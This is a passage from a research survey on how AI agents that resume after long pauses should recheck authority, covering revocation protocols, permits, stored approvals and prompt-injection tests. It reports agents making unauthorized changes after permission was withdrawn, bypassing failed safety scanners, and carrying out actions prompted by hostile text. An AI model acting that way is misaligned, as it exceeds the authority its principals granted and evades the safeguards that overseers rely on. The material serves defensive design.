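This approach relies on the memory model to select what the agent needs, and the model may leave something out. With the memory switched on, SEAgent made 68.29% of tool calls correctly on average, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent that kept its whole history. On tasks that needed two tools, the figure fell from 74.39% to 50%, although it rose somewhat on the others. The conversations were short, and the selection would be harder after two weeks of work.

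A session is a set of records, so a harness could also copy it and have only the copy read the log. The copy would lose its rights, write the repair and submit it for review. Once a reviewer had accepted the code, the original session could continue from the repaired code at its old level of authority, but it would have no record of why the test had failed.

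## The view that authority must be established again

The weakness of both Monday's approvals and the employer's table of events is that they give Thursday's agent rights that somebody settled earlier, without checking whether Ana may still release the library. On the third view, a stored session preserves the agent's work but not its rights. The harness reloads the conversation, the files and the plan, but it checks every right the agent used to have against a current record. This applies the principle of complete mediation to a program that may have been suspended for a week.

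### The intersection rule

Let *G* be the set of actions that somebody granted for the task, *P(t)* the set that the principal may take at time *t*, and *E* the set that the waking event allows. The agent's authority at that time is

*A(t)* = *G* ∩ *P(t)* ∩ *E*

so an action goes ahead only if it belongs to all three sets. The table works this out for Thursday morning. It uses the employer's entry for a failed test and assumes that Ana can still change the library's code.

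| Action | Granted for the task (*G*) | Ana may do it now (*P*) | A failed test allows it (*E*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Run the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Push to the upgrade branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Publish a release | Only once the tests pass | No | No | Refused |
| Change her new team's code | No | Yes | No | Refused |

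The stranger's request plays no part in the calculation, because text in a log adds nothing to any of the sets.

Every set rules out the release here, so this case doesn't show what each one contributes. If the repair worked, all tests passed in the afternoon, and a less careful employer had registered publication as the task for that event, the grant and the event would both allow the release, and only Ana's lost right would stop it. If Ana had kept that right and the employer had kept the actual entry, under which the agent must ask a maintainer, that entry would still stop the agent from publishing on its own.

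If a current maintainer approves the release on Friday, *P(t)* still excludes the release while Ana is the principal, so the maintainer has to become the principal for that one action.

Some identity products already compute part of the intersection. WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) describes a system in which developers set the maximum permissions for each agent, and an agent acting for a user gets only those that the user also holds. In its example, a sales agent may at most read customer records and send email. The agent gets only those two permissions when it acts for a vice president who can also edit records and change billing, and it can only read records when it acts for a support worker who has only that permission. Microsoft explains that an agent with a delegated permission to read a user's mailbox can reach only that user's data.

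WorkOS also offers agents that act for an organisation and have no user behind them. Their authority is the ceiling itself, so it would not change when Ana moved. Another limit is that the ceiling covers permissions but not resources. It can allow an agent to read customer records without specifying which customers, so the application has to check that separately.

### Checking at waking and checking before each action

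The harness could compute the intersection once, when the session wakes. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, has a similar rule that the network should reconfirm a participant's identity and scope of authorisation when it resumes after a suspension. The network also does not automatically resubmit requests that it rejected during the suspension, so the client has to confirm each one against the current status. Under these rules, a release refused to Ana's agent on Wednesday could not go through on Thursday merely because the session was running again.

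But an agent may work for hours after its session resumes. Suppose the harness checks Ana's rights at 9:00, an administrator removes her right to release at 9:30, and the agent publishes the release at 10:00. The check was correct when the harness made it, but the release is still unauthorised. To prevent this, the harness has to check again before each action that matters.

Software can make such a check by looking up Ana's rights, even hundreds of times, without interrupting her, so the evidence that people stop reading permission prompts doesn't count against this kind of check. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* treats confirmation after every step and access for a whole session as opposite extremes.

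The model cannot be relied on to notice that its authority has changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran five models on three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the data. Four of the models made the unauthorised change in every run. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it only compares the final database with the expected one.

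A larger experiment used 18 tasks on local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished its task by making an unauthorised change. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused some requests.

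| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The stronger models obeyed almost every notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status regularly. The column without a signal is partly unfair to the models, since their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. A check at waking is therefore worthwhile, because the harness can notify the model of what has changed. The check can also stop a pointless job before the agent works on it for hours. It can't catch a right withdrawn after the agent's last look, so that case still needs a check outside the model.

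### Credentials recomputed at each refresh

One way to limit the gap is to make credentials expire quickly and work out the agent's rights again each time it needs a new one. In WorkOS's system this happens as follows:

1. A user signs in. The application's server sends the user's access token to WorkOS and names the type of agent it wants to start.
2. WorkOS intersects the user's permissions with the agent's ceiling. It issues an access token, valid for five minutes in its example, and a refresh token, valid for an hour.
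3. The agent presents the access token to other services, which verify its signature and read the permissions from it.
4. Before the access token runs out, the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new pair. Each refresh token works only once, and WorkOS computes the intersection again from current records.
5. If an administrator has removed a permission in the meantime, the new access token lacks it.

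With tokens like these, Ana's agent would have lost the right to release within five minutes of her move on Wednesday. The seven-day token in her session keeps working until the following Monday. Services don't have to consult a central server about every request, but an agent can keep a right it should have lost until its access token expires.

A sleeping agent doesn't refresh its tokens, however. In WorkOS's example, the refresh token expires after an hour, and the chain of tokens expires after a day no matter how often the agent renews it. An agent that stopped on Monday would wake on Thursday without a valid token to exchange for a new one. WorkOS also refuses to renew a delegated agent's tokens once the user's sign-in has ended. The application would therefore need Ana to sign in again before the agent could even read the code.

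The intersection rule requires Ana's current rights, which a staff directory could supply while she sleeps. A system that derives them from her sign-in also needs her to be present, so the design itself creates the problem of having nobody awake to approve. A developer could avoid this by running the agent without a user, but then *P(t)* drops out of the calculation. WorkOS's account is a vendor's description of a product in early access and includes no measurements.

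### Approval attached to a mission

A fresh token reflects what Ana may do now, but not whether anyone still wants the work. If her employer cancelled the upgrade on Wednesday because the new version has a security flaw, but Ana kept all her rights, her agent's tokens would still refresh.

McGuinness, who writes about authorisation for agents, argues that approval should attach to a mission rather than a session. A mission is a record of the approved work, including its purpose, its limits and a status such as active or ended. The record is kept outside the harness, and the session holds only a reference to it. When the session resumes, the harness restores the work and then looks up the mission. If someone has ended the mission, the session keeps its data but does nothing. McGuinness reasons that engineers build sessions to survive restarts, dropped connections and expired tokens, so a session's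 survival is no evidence that anyone still approves of the work.

McGuinness's draft standard, *OAuth Mission* (2026), applies this to OAuth, the protocol that many services use to give one application limited access to another. Every access token issued under a mission carries that mission's authority, and the server issues tokens only if the mission's status allows it. The draft leaves checks on individual actions to an optional layer, which the companion document *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes. In that layer, decisions about consequential actions must take the mission into account, but the resource's current policy determines the final answer. The mission supplies *G*, and the resource's policy supplies at least part of *P(t)*.

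A mission record stays accurate only if people update it. If nobody reports that Ana has moved, her mission stays active, so the harness still has to look up her rights. It also has to decide what to do if the mission server is unreachable. It could stop everything, which is safe but means one server's failure stops every agent, or it could continue on the last answer it received. A sensible compromise would depend on the action. The agent could keep reading code and running tests for a while on a recent answer, but would need a live one before publishing anything.

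### Checks at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro moves the check into the service that makes a change permanent, such as a database or a package registry. Under what *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* calls commit-time authorisation, the service applies a change only if it has a complete and current justification for exactly that change. A justification has up to five parts:

- A live grant. Somebody entitled to approve the action has done so and has not withdrawn the approval.
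- Current premises. The facts behind the approval still hold, for instance that the code is the version the approver saw.
- Completed dependencies, such as a test run that has finished.
- An exact binding. The request has the same target, operation and content as the approved one.
- An eligible path. Nobody has cancelled or replaced the piece of work that the request came from.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro's example concerns a support ticket, but it also applies to Ana's library. A maintainer approves the release of version 7. The agent then changes the code to version 8, and the maintainer approves that too but withdraws the second approval after finding a bug. A check that tests each condition separately might find that the approval for version 7 is still in force and that the approval for version 8 matches the current code. Every part would pass,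 although no approval still in force covers version 8. In logical notation, the requirement is ∃*J* ∀*c* (a single justification *J* satisfies every condition *c*), whereas the separate tests establish only ∀*c* ∃*J* (every condition has some justification that satisfies it).

The service must also perform the check and the change as one indivisible operation, for example in one database transaction. A revocation then comes either before the operation and makes it fail, or after it, when it is too late to stop the change. A separate check is not enough, even immediately before the write. On three test services, a defence that checked the resource at that point missed every revocation that arrived between the check and the write, while checks inside the write caught all of them.

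Failures like this have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after the facts had changed. OpenClaw, for example, ran an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents, and ran a queued action even though its owner had since tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across products.

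The test closest to Ana's situation used LangChain, a library for building agents, whose approval feature pauses a session until a person answers. When the session resumes, LangChain runs the approved call without looking at the current state. In 23 runs, the owner changed something during the pause, and all 28 waiting writes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so neither a better model nor a better prompt could have helped. With the check in place, the adapter refused all 28. In the 20 runs with the four larger models, the agents then read the current state and made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

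An unattended agent can still have something useful to do after a refusal. In another test, agents had to fix two old bugs in a Python library and publish the result, but the owner revoked their right to publish to production without telling them. Without a check of the grant, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, they never did. In 11 of the 12 runs they published to a staging area (a separate copy for testing), for which they had a different grant, and in the other they stopped. Staging was the fallback in the release instructions, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves. Ana's employer could likewise decide in advance that an agent without the right to release should prepare the package and leave it for a maintainer.

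### Two services and a short-lived permit

A single transaction is impossible if one organisation records the rights and another makes the change. Ana's employer records who may release the library, but the registry holds the packages. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The registry uses up the permit in the same operation that publishes the package.

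If the owner revokes the approval after issuing the permit, the permit still works until it expires. If the permit lasts *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of a common time, the registry can act no later than *τ* + 2*ε* after the permit was issued. Short-lived access tokens have a similar gap, but a permit exposes only one action. The tests used permit lifetimes between ten milliseconds and ten seconds.

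The delay is small. Santos-Grueiro's checking component, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the check compared with a simpler one that applied the same policy. The complete path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that has been paused for three days. Competition for the same record is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change one record with approvals for its current version, only one succeeded, because its change put the other 15 approvals out of date. A policy that ties an approval to an entire record can also refuse a write because of a change in an unrelated field.

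The guarantee covers only facts that the policy lists and changes that pass through the protected service. The experiments used synthetic tasks and a few systems, and Santos-Grueiro did not test outages of the approval service. Ana's employer cannot add such a check to a public registry. It could instead keep the release token in a proxy that looks up the releaser's rights before each use. A tiny gap would remain between the lookup and the publication, but the agent would never hold the token.

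### Recovery after a failure

Sessions often resume because something broke, and an agent that works around a failure may also work around a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another upload tool and skip the scan. In 249 runs with a deliberate failure in a protective service, seven models dropped a required protection 41 times. In further tests, agents continued to plan unprotected operations in 68 runs after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing.

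Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS, which lets agents change their plans but not the conditions on their actions:

1. The host keeps a list of conditions for each kind of sensitive action. The agent can't change this list.
2. When a step fails, the agent may propose a new plan. ARGUS tries it in isolation, using copies of the relevant files and records, and rejects it if a sensitive step would come before its conditions hold.
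3. An acceptable plan gets an identifier that works once and only while the relevant state stays the same.
4. Before each real step, ARGUS checks the conditions again. An optional live layer also looks up the current authorisation, including its owner, scope, policy version and expiry.

To test the live layer, Ma and colleagues scripted 448 cases involving files, uploads, database queries and payments. Half used a static version of ARGUS that relied on the authorisation recorded at the start. In 112 cases for each version, the authorisation was out of date by the final step, for example because it had expired or now belonged to someone else. The live version rejected all 112 operations and the static version rejected none.

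The static version's zero is unsurprising, since it could not detect these changes. A system that refused everything would also have rejected all 112, so the legitimate cases matter just as much. The live version let the agent recover in 16 of 16 cases where its authority was still valid, and in another 16 of 16 after it had replaced outdated evidence. When a payment fee rose from 20 to 21, the check required a new approval even though the fee was still within the permitted limit.

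In 16 of the 112 cases the authorisation service did not respond, and the live version refused to act. Refusing is the right choice for a payment, but it makes the authorisation service a new target. The attacker Ma and colleagues describe can already disable protective services, for example by using up a quota that several applications share. Against ARGUS, such an attacker could no longer get an unprotected action through but might still stop an agent's sensitive work.

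How the system refuses a step also affects whether unattended work gets done. In runs with real models and failing services, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe steps, and 21 of 33 when it also explained which compliant steps remained. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while another model gained little. The authorisation tests involved no model choices and ran on one local system. Ma and colleagues note that these tests don't cover payments that an agent plans itself or revocation across a large distributed service.

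### Grants that close with their subtask

A late check matters less if the agent has fewer rights that it could misuse. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent extra access for one part of a task and takes it back when that part is done. Before the task begins, somebody writes a contract that lists what access the agent starts with, what it may request, what is forbidden, and which events end a grant.

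In the running example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file, *api.py*, to another, *serialization.py*:

1. The agent starts with access to *api.py*, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to *serialization.py*, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO opens a grant and adds temporary handles for the file to the tools that the model can see.
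4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO accepts the test result in step 5 because it started the tests itself. The model cannot close or extend a grant merely by writing that it has finished a subtask. The model may still have the file's name, but it needs a new grant to open the file.

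Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs, both versions finished the task without going outside its scope. When the agent then tried to use the old access again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the version-control data or send something over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the other version carried them out. These cases were built to test the mechanism, so they don't indicate how often real attacks would succeed.

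Agents finish fewer tasks when their grants are closed. Across 42 combinations of contract and model on real code repositories, the agents finished 31 tasks with PORTICO and 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed a grant too early or had no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't request the grant again. An unattended agent would stop in these situations. For a routine repair, the contract could let a fresh test result reopen the grant without involving a person, but a test result would be a poor basis for reopening the right to publish.

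For a session that sleeps, the attraction is that rights end when the work does rather than at a fixed time. Ana's agent would get the right to release only after the tests had passed and would lose it after publishing, so on Thursday it would have no release right for the stranger to exploit. But a grant open when the session went to sleep would still be open when it woke, unless the contract treated going to sleep as an event that closes grants. PORTICO also wouldn't detect Ana's move by itself. Her employer's systems would have to send it an authenticated revocation.

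PORTICO enforces whatever contract it is given, even a bad one, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work it takes to write a contract. The guarantee also depends on every tool call passing through PORTICO and on PORTICO correctly identifying what each call would do. The tests covered only coding tools.

### Revocation that reaches sub-agents and queued work

Before it stopped on Monday, Ana's agent may have started a sub-agent, left a message in a queue or set a timer. Each can extend her authority. A sub-agent usually has the same permissions as the agent that started it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI across 599 possible outcomes and found exceptions only in Gemini CLI, where some specialised sub-agents had much less authority. Taking a right away from the main agent may therefore leave working copies of it elsewhere.

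To revoke a right correctly, a system also has to record where each copy came from. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an administrator lets a manager use a channel, and the manager passes this permission on to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant for the same channel. After the manager's permission is revoked, the agent may still post if the second grant came from the administrator, but not if it came from the manager. Before then, the agent has the same permission in both cases, so storing only a session's current permissions wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

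In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask how anyone can know that a revoked authority has stopped working. Even after an administrator receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its token, and sees its process end, a remote worker may still act on a message the task had already placed in a queue. Zhu and Wang call an original source of authority a root. A root is quiescent after a revocation if no protected service can accept another action that relies on it, and if there is a record of every relevant action that each service accepted before it began refusing them. Work under other roots can continue, including work by the same agents.

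Their protocol reaches this state in stages:

1. A central ledger gives every root a version number. To revoke Ana's authority, it retires the current version, and from then on nobody can issue or pass on rights under it.
2. The system finds everything that still depends on the old version, such as sub-agents, tokens, queued messages and timers.
3. Every service that can make a lasting change sets up a fence, a rule that makes it refuse all further actions under the old version.
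4. Each dependent item has to end, expire or move to another valid root. Each message already on its way between services needs a recorded outcome.
5. The services sign reports of what they have done, and a verifier combines them.

The verifier returns one of three answers. "Quiescent" means all the evidence is there, "not quiescent" means something is known to still be active, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never counts a missing report as a success, however long it has waited.

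If either Ana's authority or a maintainer's was enough for a sub-agent to act, it may continue under the maintainer's after an explicit switch to that root that covers the same remaining work. If it needed both, it has to stop.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, all of which ended as expected. In the most informative cases, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the revocation began. Cancelling the task produced a confirmation, but the service still accepted the late action in both runs. Retiring the root without a fence didn't stop the action either. With both the retirement and the fence, the service refused the action in both runs, and also after a restart. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records. The actions were harmless entries in a local ledger, so the tests support the protocol's logic but not its use with real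 cloud services.

A fence can't undo an action that a service accepted after the ledger retired the root but before the fence was up. The action stands, and the protocol only records it. If Ana's agent had published a faulty release in those minutes on Wednesday, other developers might already have installed it. Withdrawing the release would be a new action that needs its own authority, which Ana no longer has. If the agent had published only one of two packages that belong together, a maintainer would have to publish the other or withdraw the first. A harness can make this less likely by getting permission for both packages before publishing either.

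The certificate is also reliable only if the list of services behind it includes every route to a lasting change and each route passes through a fence. A service that offers no fence, no reliable expiry and no way to check what it has done cannot supply the evidence, so the answer stays indeterminate. For Ana's release token, the registry would have to let her employer cancel it and then confirm that it no longer works. Otherwise nobody could certify on Thursday that her old right had ended, and her employer would have to wait until the seven days were over.

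## Whether an earlier approval still fits when the session wakes

The checks in the last section establish whether a right still exists. Nobody has withdrawn Ana's two approvals, but they may no longer make sense on Thursday. That depends partly on what the harness stored when she gave them, which is usually less than she saw on the screen.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work goes on. A call that was valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. The main factual question dividing the three views is how quickly authority decays. If a stored approval rarely covers anything new, a session can keep it with little risk. If approvals soon cover most of what an agent might do, the harness needs either limits based on the waking event or a fresh check. *When Consent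 Outlives Context*, from September 2026, has the most direct measurements.

### What coding agents store after an approval

The researchers examined the source code of eight coding agents: Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose, OpenCode, Cline, Continue, OpenHands and Aider. In each, they traced the logic back from where the program decides whether to ask for approval to where it receives a person's earlier answer. This showed which details of an approved action each program keeps, which later actions match them and how long the record lasts. They then created approvals in the products themselves and changed one detail at a time to confirm their findings.

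The products keep very different amounts of detail. Suppose a person permanently approves the command *python3 runner.py*, which runs one script:

| Agent | What the record keeps | What it later allows |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The start of the command, here *python3 runner.py* | Commands that begin the same way |
| Gemini CLI | The program, *python3* | Any command that runs Python |
| Goose | The tool, *shell* | Any shell command |

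Gemini CLI does the same with less powerful programs. When someone approves *chmod 644 note.txt*, which changes the access rights of one file, Gemini CLI creates a rule that allows *chmod* on any file.

All three products write these records to a settings file, so an approval outlasts the session that produced it. Codex's record is the narrowest, but the file sits in a folder shared by all the user's projects, so a rule from one project applies in the next without the task or the reason that led to it. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues ask which user, task or tool may use any stored item (its scope) and where the item came from (its provenance). Goose's stored entry doesn't show either for a particular command.

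Frameworks also differ in how they match a one-time approval to an action. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain matches a person's answers to the waiting calls by their position in the list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the person confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the answer to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes and could measure eight. In four of those eight, what executes after approval can be changed by whoever resumes the run, by added code or by a stored history.

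### How fast approvals accumulate

To measure the growth of permanent approvals, *When Consent Outlives Context* defines conditional history exposure. This is the share of actions that would have needed approval at the start but no longer do after *h* ordinary tasks:

CHE(*h*) = Pr(action *a* runs without asking after *h* tasks | *a* needed approval at the start)

The condition excludes actions that never needed approval, so the measure reflects only the effect of the stored records. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers measured exposure on actions they had kept out of the history.

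Goose reached 1.00 after one task, so nothing in the test would have prompted the user again. Gemini CLI rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks.

A small example shows why the curves differ so much. An agent has one shell tool and ten commands still to run, each of which would have needed approval on the first day. Two run tests. Three use the version-control program Git to push to the upgrade branch, push to the main branch and mark a release. Two run the Python scripts *build.py* and *release.py*. The last three delete a folder, download a file and upload a package to the registry. The user permanently approves one test command in the first task, the push to the upgrade branch in the second and *build.py* in the third.

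| What the record covers | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact command | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The program | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The whole tool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If an approval is recorded for a whole tool, permission to run a test also allows the agent to upload a package. If it is recorded for a single program, the upload still needs approval, but the approval for the third task also covers *release.py*, which may upload a package too.

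The general pattern follows from how often each kind of record comes up. Suppose a share *q*ₖ of later actions needs record *k*, and each task creates that record with probability *p*ₖ, independently of the others. The expected exposure after *h* tasks is then

Σₖ *q*ₖ [1 − (1 − *p*ₖ)ʰ]

If every action needs the same record and every task creates it, every action is exposed after one task. If only one task in 50 creates a record, there is a 73% chance that it exists after 64 tasks. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is 6%. Program names are often among the more common records, and exact commands among the rarer ones.

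Exposure also depends on how much future work resembles past work, which helps explain why Codex and OpenCode had such similar results despite their different rules. Ana's agent works on one library and repeats the same few commands, so even exact records might cover more of its later actions than they did in the benchmark, including many she would want it to take without asking. The measure counts harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so a figure of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the newly permitted actions are risky.

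People also don't make every approval permanent. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 16 people using a conventional permission dialog chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of decisions. At that rate, a whole-tool record for the shell would appear after seven or eight prompts on average. Thirteen of the 16 said they used the option simply to dismiss prompts.

### What happened when agents met hostile content

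More exposure matters only if an agent tries to do something it shouldn't. *When Consent Outlives Context* tested this on 508 cases from AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks on which Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent. Each case combines an ordinary task, such as managing a calendar or paying a bill, with hostile text that the agent encounters while doing it. Six models worked through the cases with approvals from between zero and 64 earlier tasks. The study fixed those approval histories in advance, without checking whether they would cover the harmful action.

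An attack succeeded only if the model attempted the action, a stored approval let it through, and the action had the intended effect. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the product was

0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279

With no history, the model attempted the harmful action almost as often (0.368), but the harness stopped every attempt. The stored approvals therefore changed what the harness let through but had little effect on the model's behavior. The same was broadly true of the other models, except that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made fewer attempts as its history grew, from 90% of cases to 48%.

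The researchers then kept the 64-task history and changed only the rule for reusing approvals. They tested three kinds of stored record and two systems that tie permission to the current task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task, listing the tools and arguments the task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which authorises only the operations that the user's request implies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the four clearly affected models.

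| Model | Whole tool | Wider group, such as an email domain | Exact resource | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, had near-zero rates of harmful actions under every rule. Llama attempted the harmful action in about 3% of cases, and Claude attempted it once at each history length. By the end, the stored approvals would have let nearly all of those attempts through, so the safety came from the models' behaviour rather than the harness. A developer who relied on that behaviour would lose the protection by switching models.

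The drop from whole-tool to exact records is the most useful result for harness design, because it required no change to the model. The zeros under PAuth are less informative because every harmful action lay outside the current task, so a rule that allows only the task's own actions had to block it. The researchers also tested only PAuth's task limit, without its checks on where values come from, and only Progent's initial policy, without later updates.

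The comparison also treats every new prompt as a refusal, because the harness withheld any action without a matching approval. The evidence on approval fatigue showed that tired users often approve dangerous requests, so some of these attacks would have succeeded even with no stored approvals. The figures therefore count the attacks that a new prompt could have stopped, which is more than a typical user would have stopped.

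### Why an exact match can still be wrong

Even with exact records, 1% to 4% of attacks succeeded against the affected models. For example, a record that allows messages to one colleague specifies the recipient but not the reason for writing, so it also allows a message prompted by hostile text.

With coding agents, an approved command can also do something different after the files it uses have changed. The researchers tested this on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases where the approved action stayed the same but a dependency changed, such as a script, program or software library. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points, with Goose affected most and Codex least. In the two cases where a script's contents changed, the increases were 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they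 show that Codex's narrower matching did not solve the problem.

Similar failures have reached released products. Santos-Grueiro found that an approval had survived a change in five advisories, including ones for Cursor and OpenClaw. Cursor kept an approval for a tool server after someone edited the command behind it. OpenClaw ran a different program under an approved name because the list of folders it searched had changed, and it used an approved folder after a link had been redirected. According to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file, which addresses the redirected link but not the other two problems.

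*When Consent Outlives Context* concludes that a harness should store the circumstances an approval depended on and ask for approval again if they change in a way that matters. The commit-time check described earlier would do this for a release, because a changed package needs a new approval.

Ana's test command is a harder case. Her agent's job is to edit the code and rerun the tests, so a record tied to the exact contents of the files would expire after every edit. A record that ignored the contents would leave the gap described earlier, in which an edited test could publish the library. The better solution is probably to limit what the test process can do, for instance by running it without the release token or access to the registry. The approval could then remain valid after ordinary edits because those edits could do less harm. *When Consent Outlives Context* leaves open which circumstances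 a record needs for each kind of tool.

### Records that cover a limited area

A harness can record an approval as a boundary that is wider than one exact command but narrower than a whole tool. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which describes each call by what it reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect it has. When a user approves a search in one project folder, ConLeash can offer to allow later searches there. It asks again if the agent searches elsewhere or tries to delete something.

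Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary the user had previously approved. Whole-tool approvals unsurprisingly caught none of these, while ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's auto mode caught only six, because it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it exceeds an earlier approval. In one session, the user had approved work in one project, and auto mode let the agent delete a folder in another.

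This comparison favours ConLeash, since Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. But it shows that a second model reviewing each action can miss an outdated approval. Participants in the user study still often chose "Always Allow" when it applied only within a boundary (46.3% of decisions), and 41.9% of calls then went through on an earlier approval.

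ConLeash's policy language can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so the approval Ana gave for one folder on Monday would still be valid on Thursday or a month later. ConLeash also uses a language model to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average. That delay would annoy someone at a keyboard but hardly matters when a session has been inactive for three days.

### What it costs to tie approval to the task

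The two task-based systems removed nearly all the successful attacks by giving up most of the convenience of a stored approval. An action the agent needs again in a later task has to qualify again, which can mean more prompts for people who already tire of them.

Progent reduces the number of questions by requiring approval, whether from a person or software, only for policy updates that add permissions. As the agent learns more about the task, a model proposes updates. A solver, which is ordinary software that works by logic, then checks whether each update would allow anything new. Updates that only remove permissions take effect at once. In tests on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates needed approval.

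They also compared several ways of handling those requests. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Refusing every expansion was the safest automatic setting. This would suit a session that wakes with nobody available, but some tasks can't finish that way. For example, if the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the email. Automatically approving every expansion lets such tasks continue. This setting still cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, but the safeguard then depends on the model that proposes the updates.

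PAuth moves the check to the services that the agent calls. Each service translates the user's request into the exact calls it should expect, and signs the values it returns so that the agent can't alter them. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance and the bank reports $400, a payment of $100 to the right account goes through and a payment of $101 triggers a question. The agent keeps no permission after the task is complete.

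Sharma and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. PAuth stopped all 634 calls, but only 71 of the original tasks ran without a question. The other 29 left out details or referred the agent to another document, and raised questions until Sharma and colleagues rewrote them. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. The other conditions matter more than the money, because every service needs a language model and the user has to state the task precisely and review it carefully before submitting it.

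Ana's request partly meets those conditions. "Release when the tests pass" contains a condition that a service could check, so PAuth should not allow a release merely because a stranger asked the agent to skip the tests. But nobody could have listed on Monday the code changes needed to fix Thursday's failure. If the repair made the tests pass, the release would match her request. PAuth would not block it even if Ana had since lost permission to release the library, because a separate access rule covers that permission.

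### What remains unknown about sessions woken by events

A task limit prevents an approval for one task from being used in another, but it doesn't make the approval expire during a pause. Ana's upgrade is a single task from Monday to Thursday, so under a task limit her approvals could remain valid throughout, unless the harness treated the webhook as the start of a new task.

That choice also determines the agent's policy. If Progent generated the policy from Ana's original request, the policy might allow the release. If Progent used the employer's entry for a failed test, the policy would allow only the repair. If the harness passed Progent the webhook's body as the user's task, the stranger's text would help determine what the policy allows.

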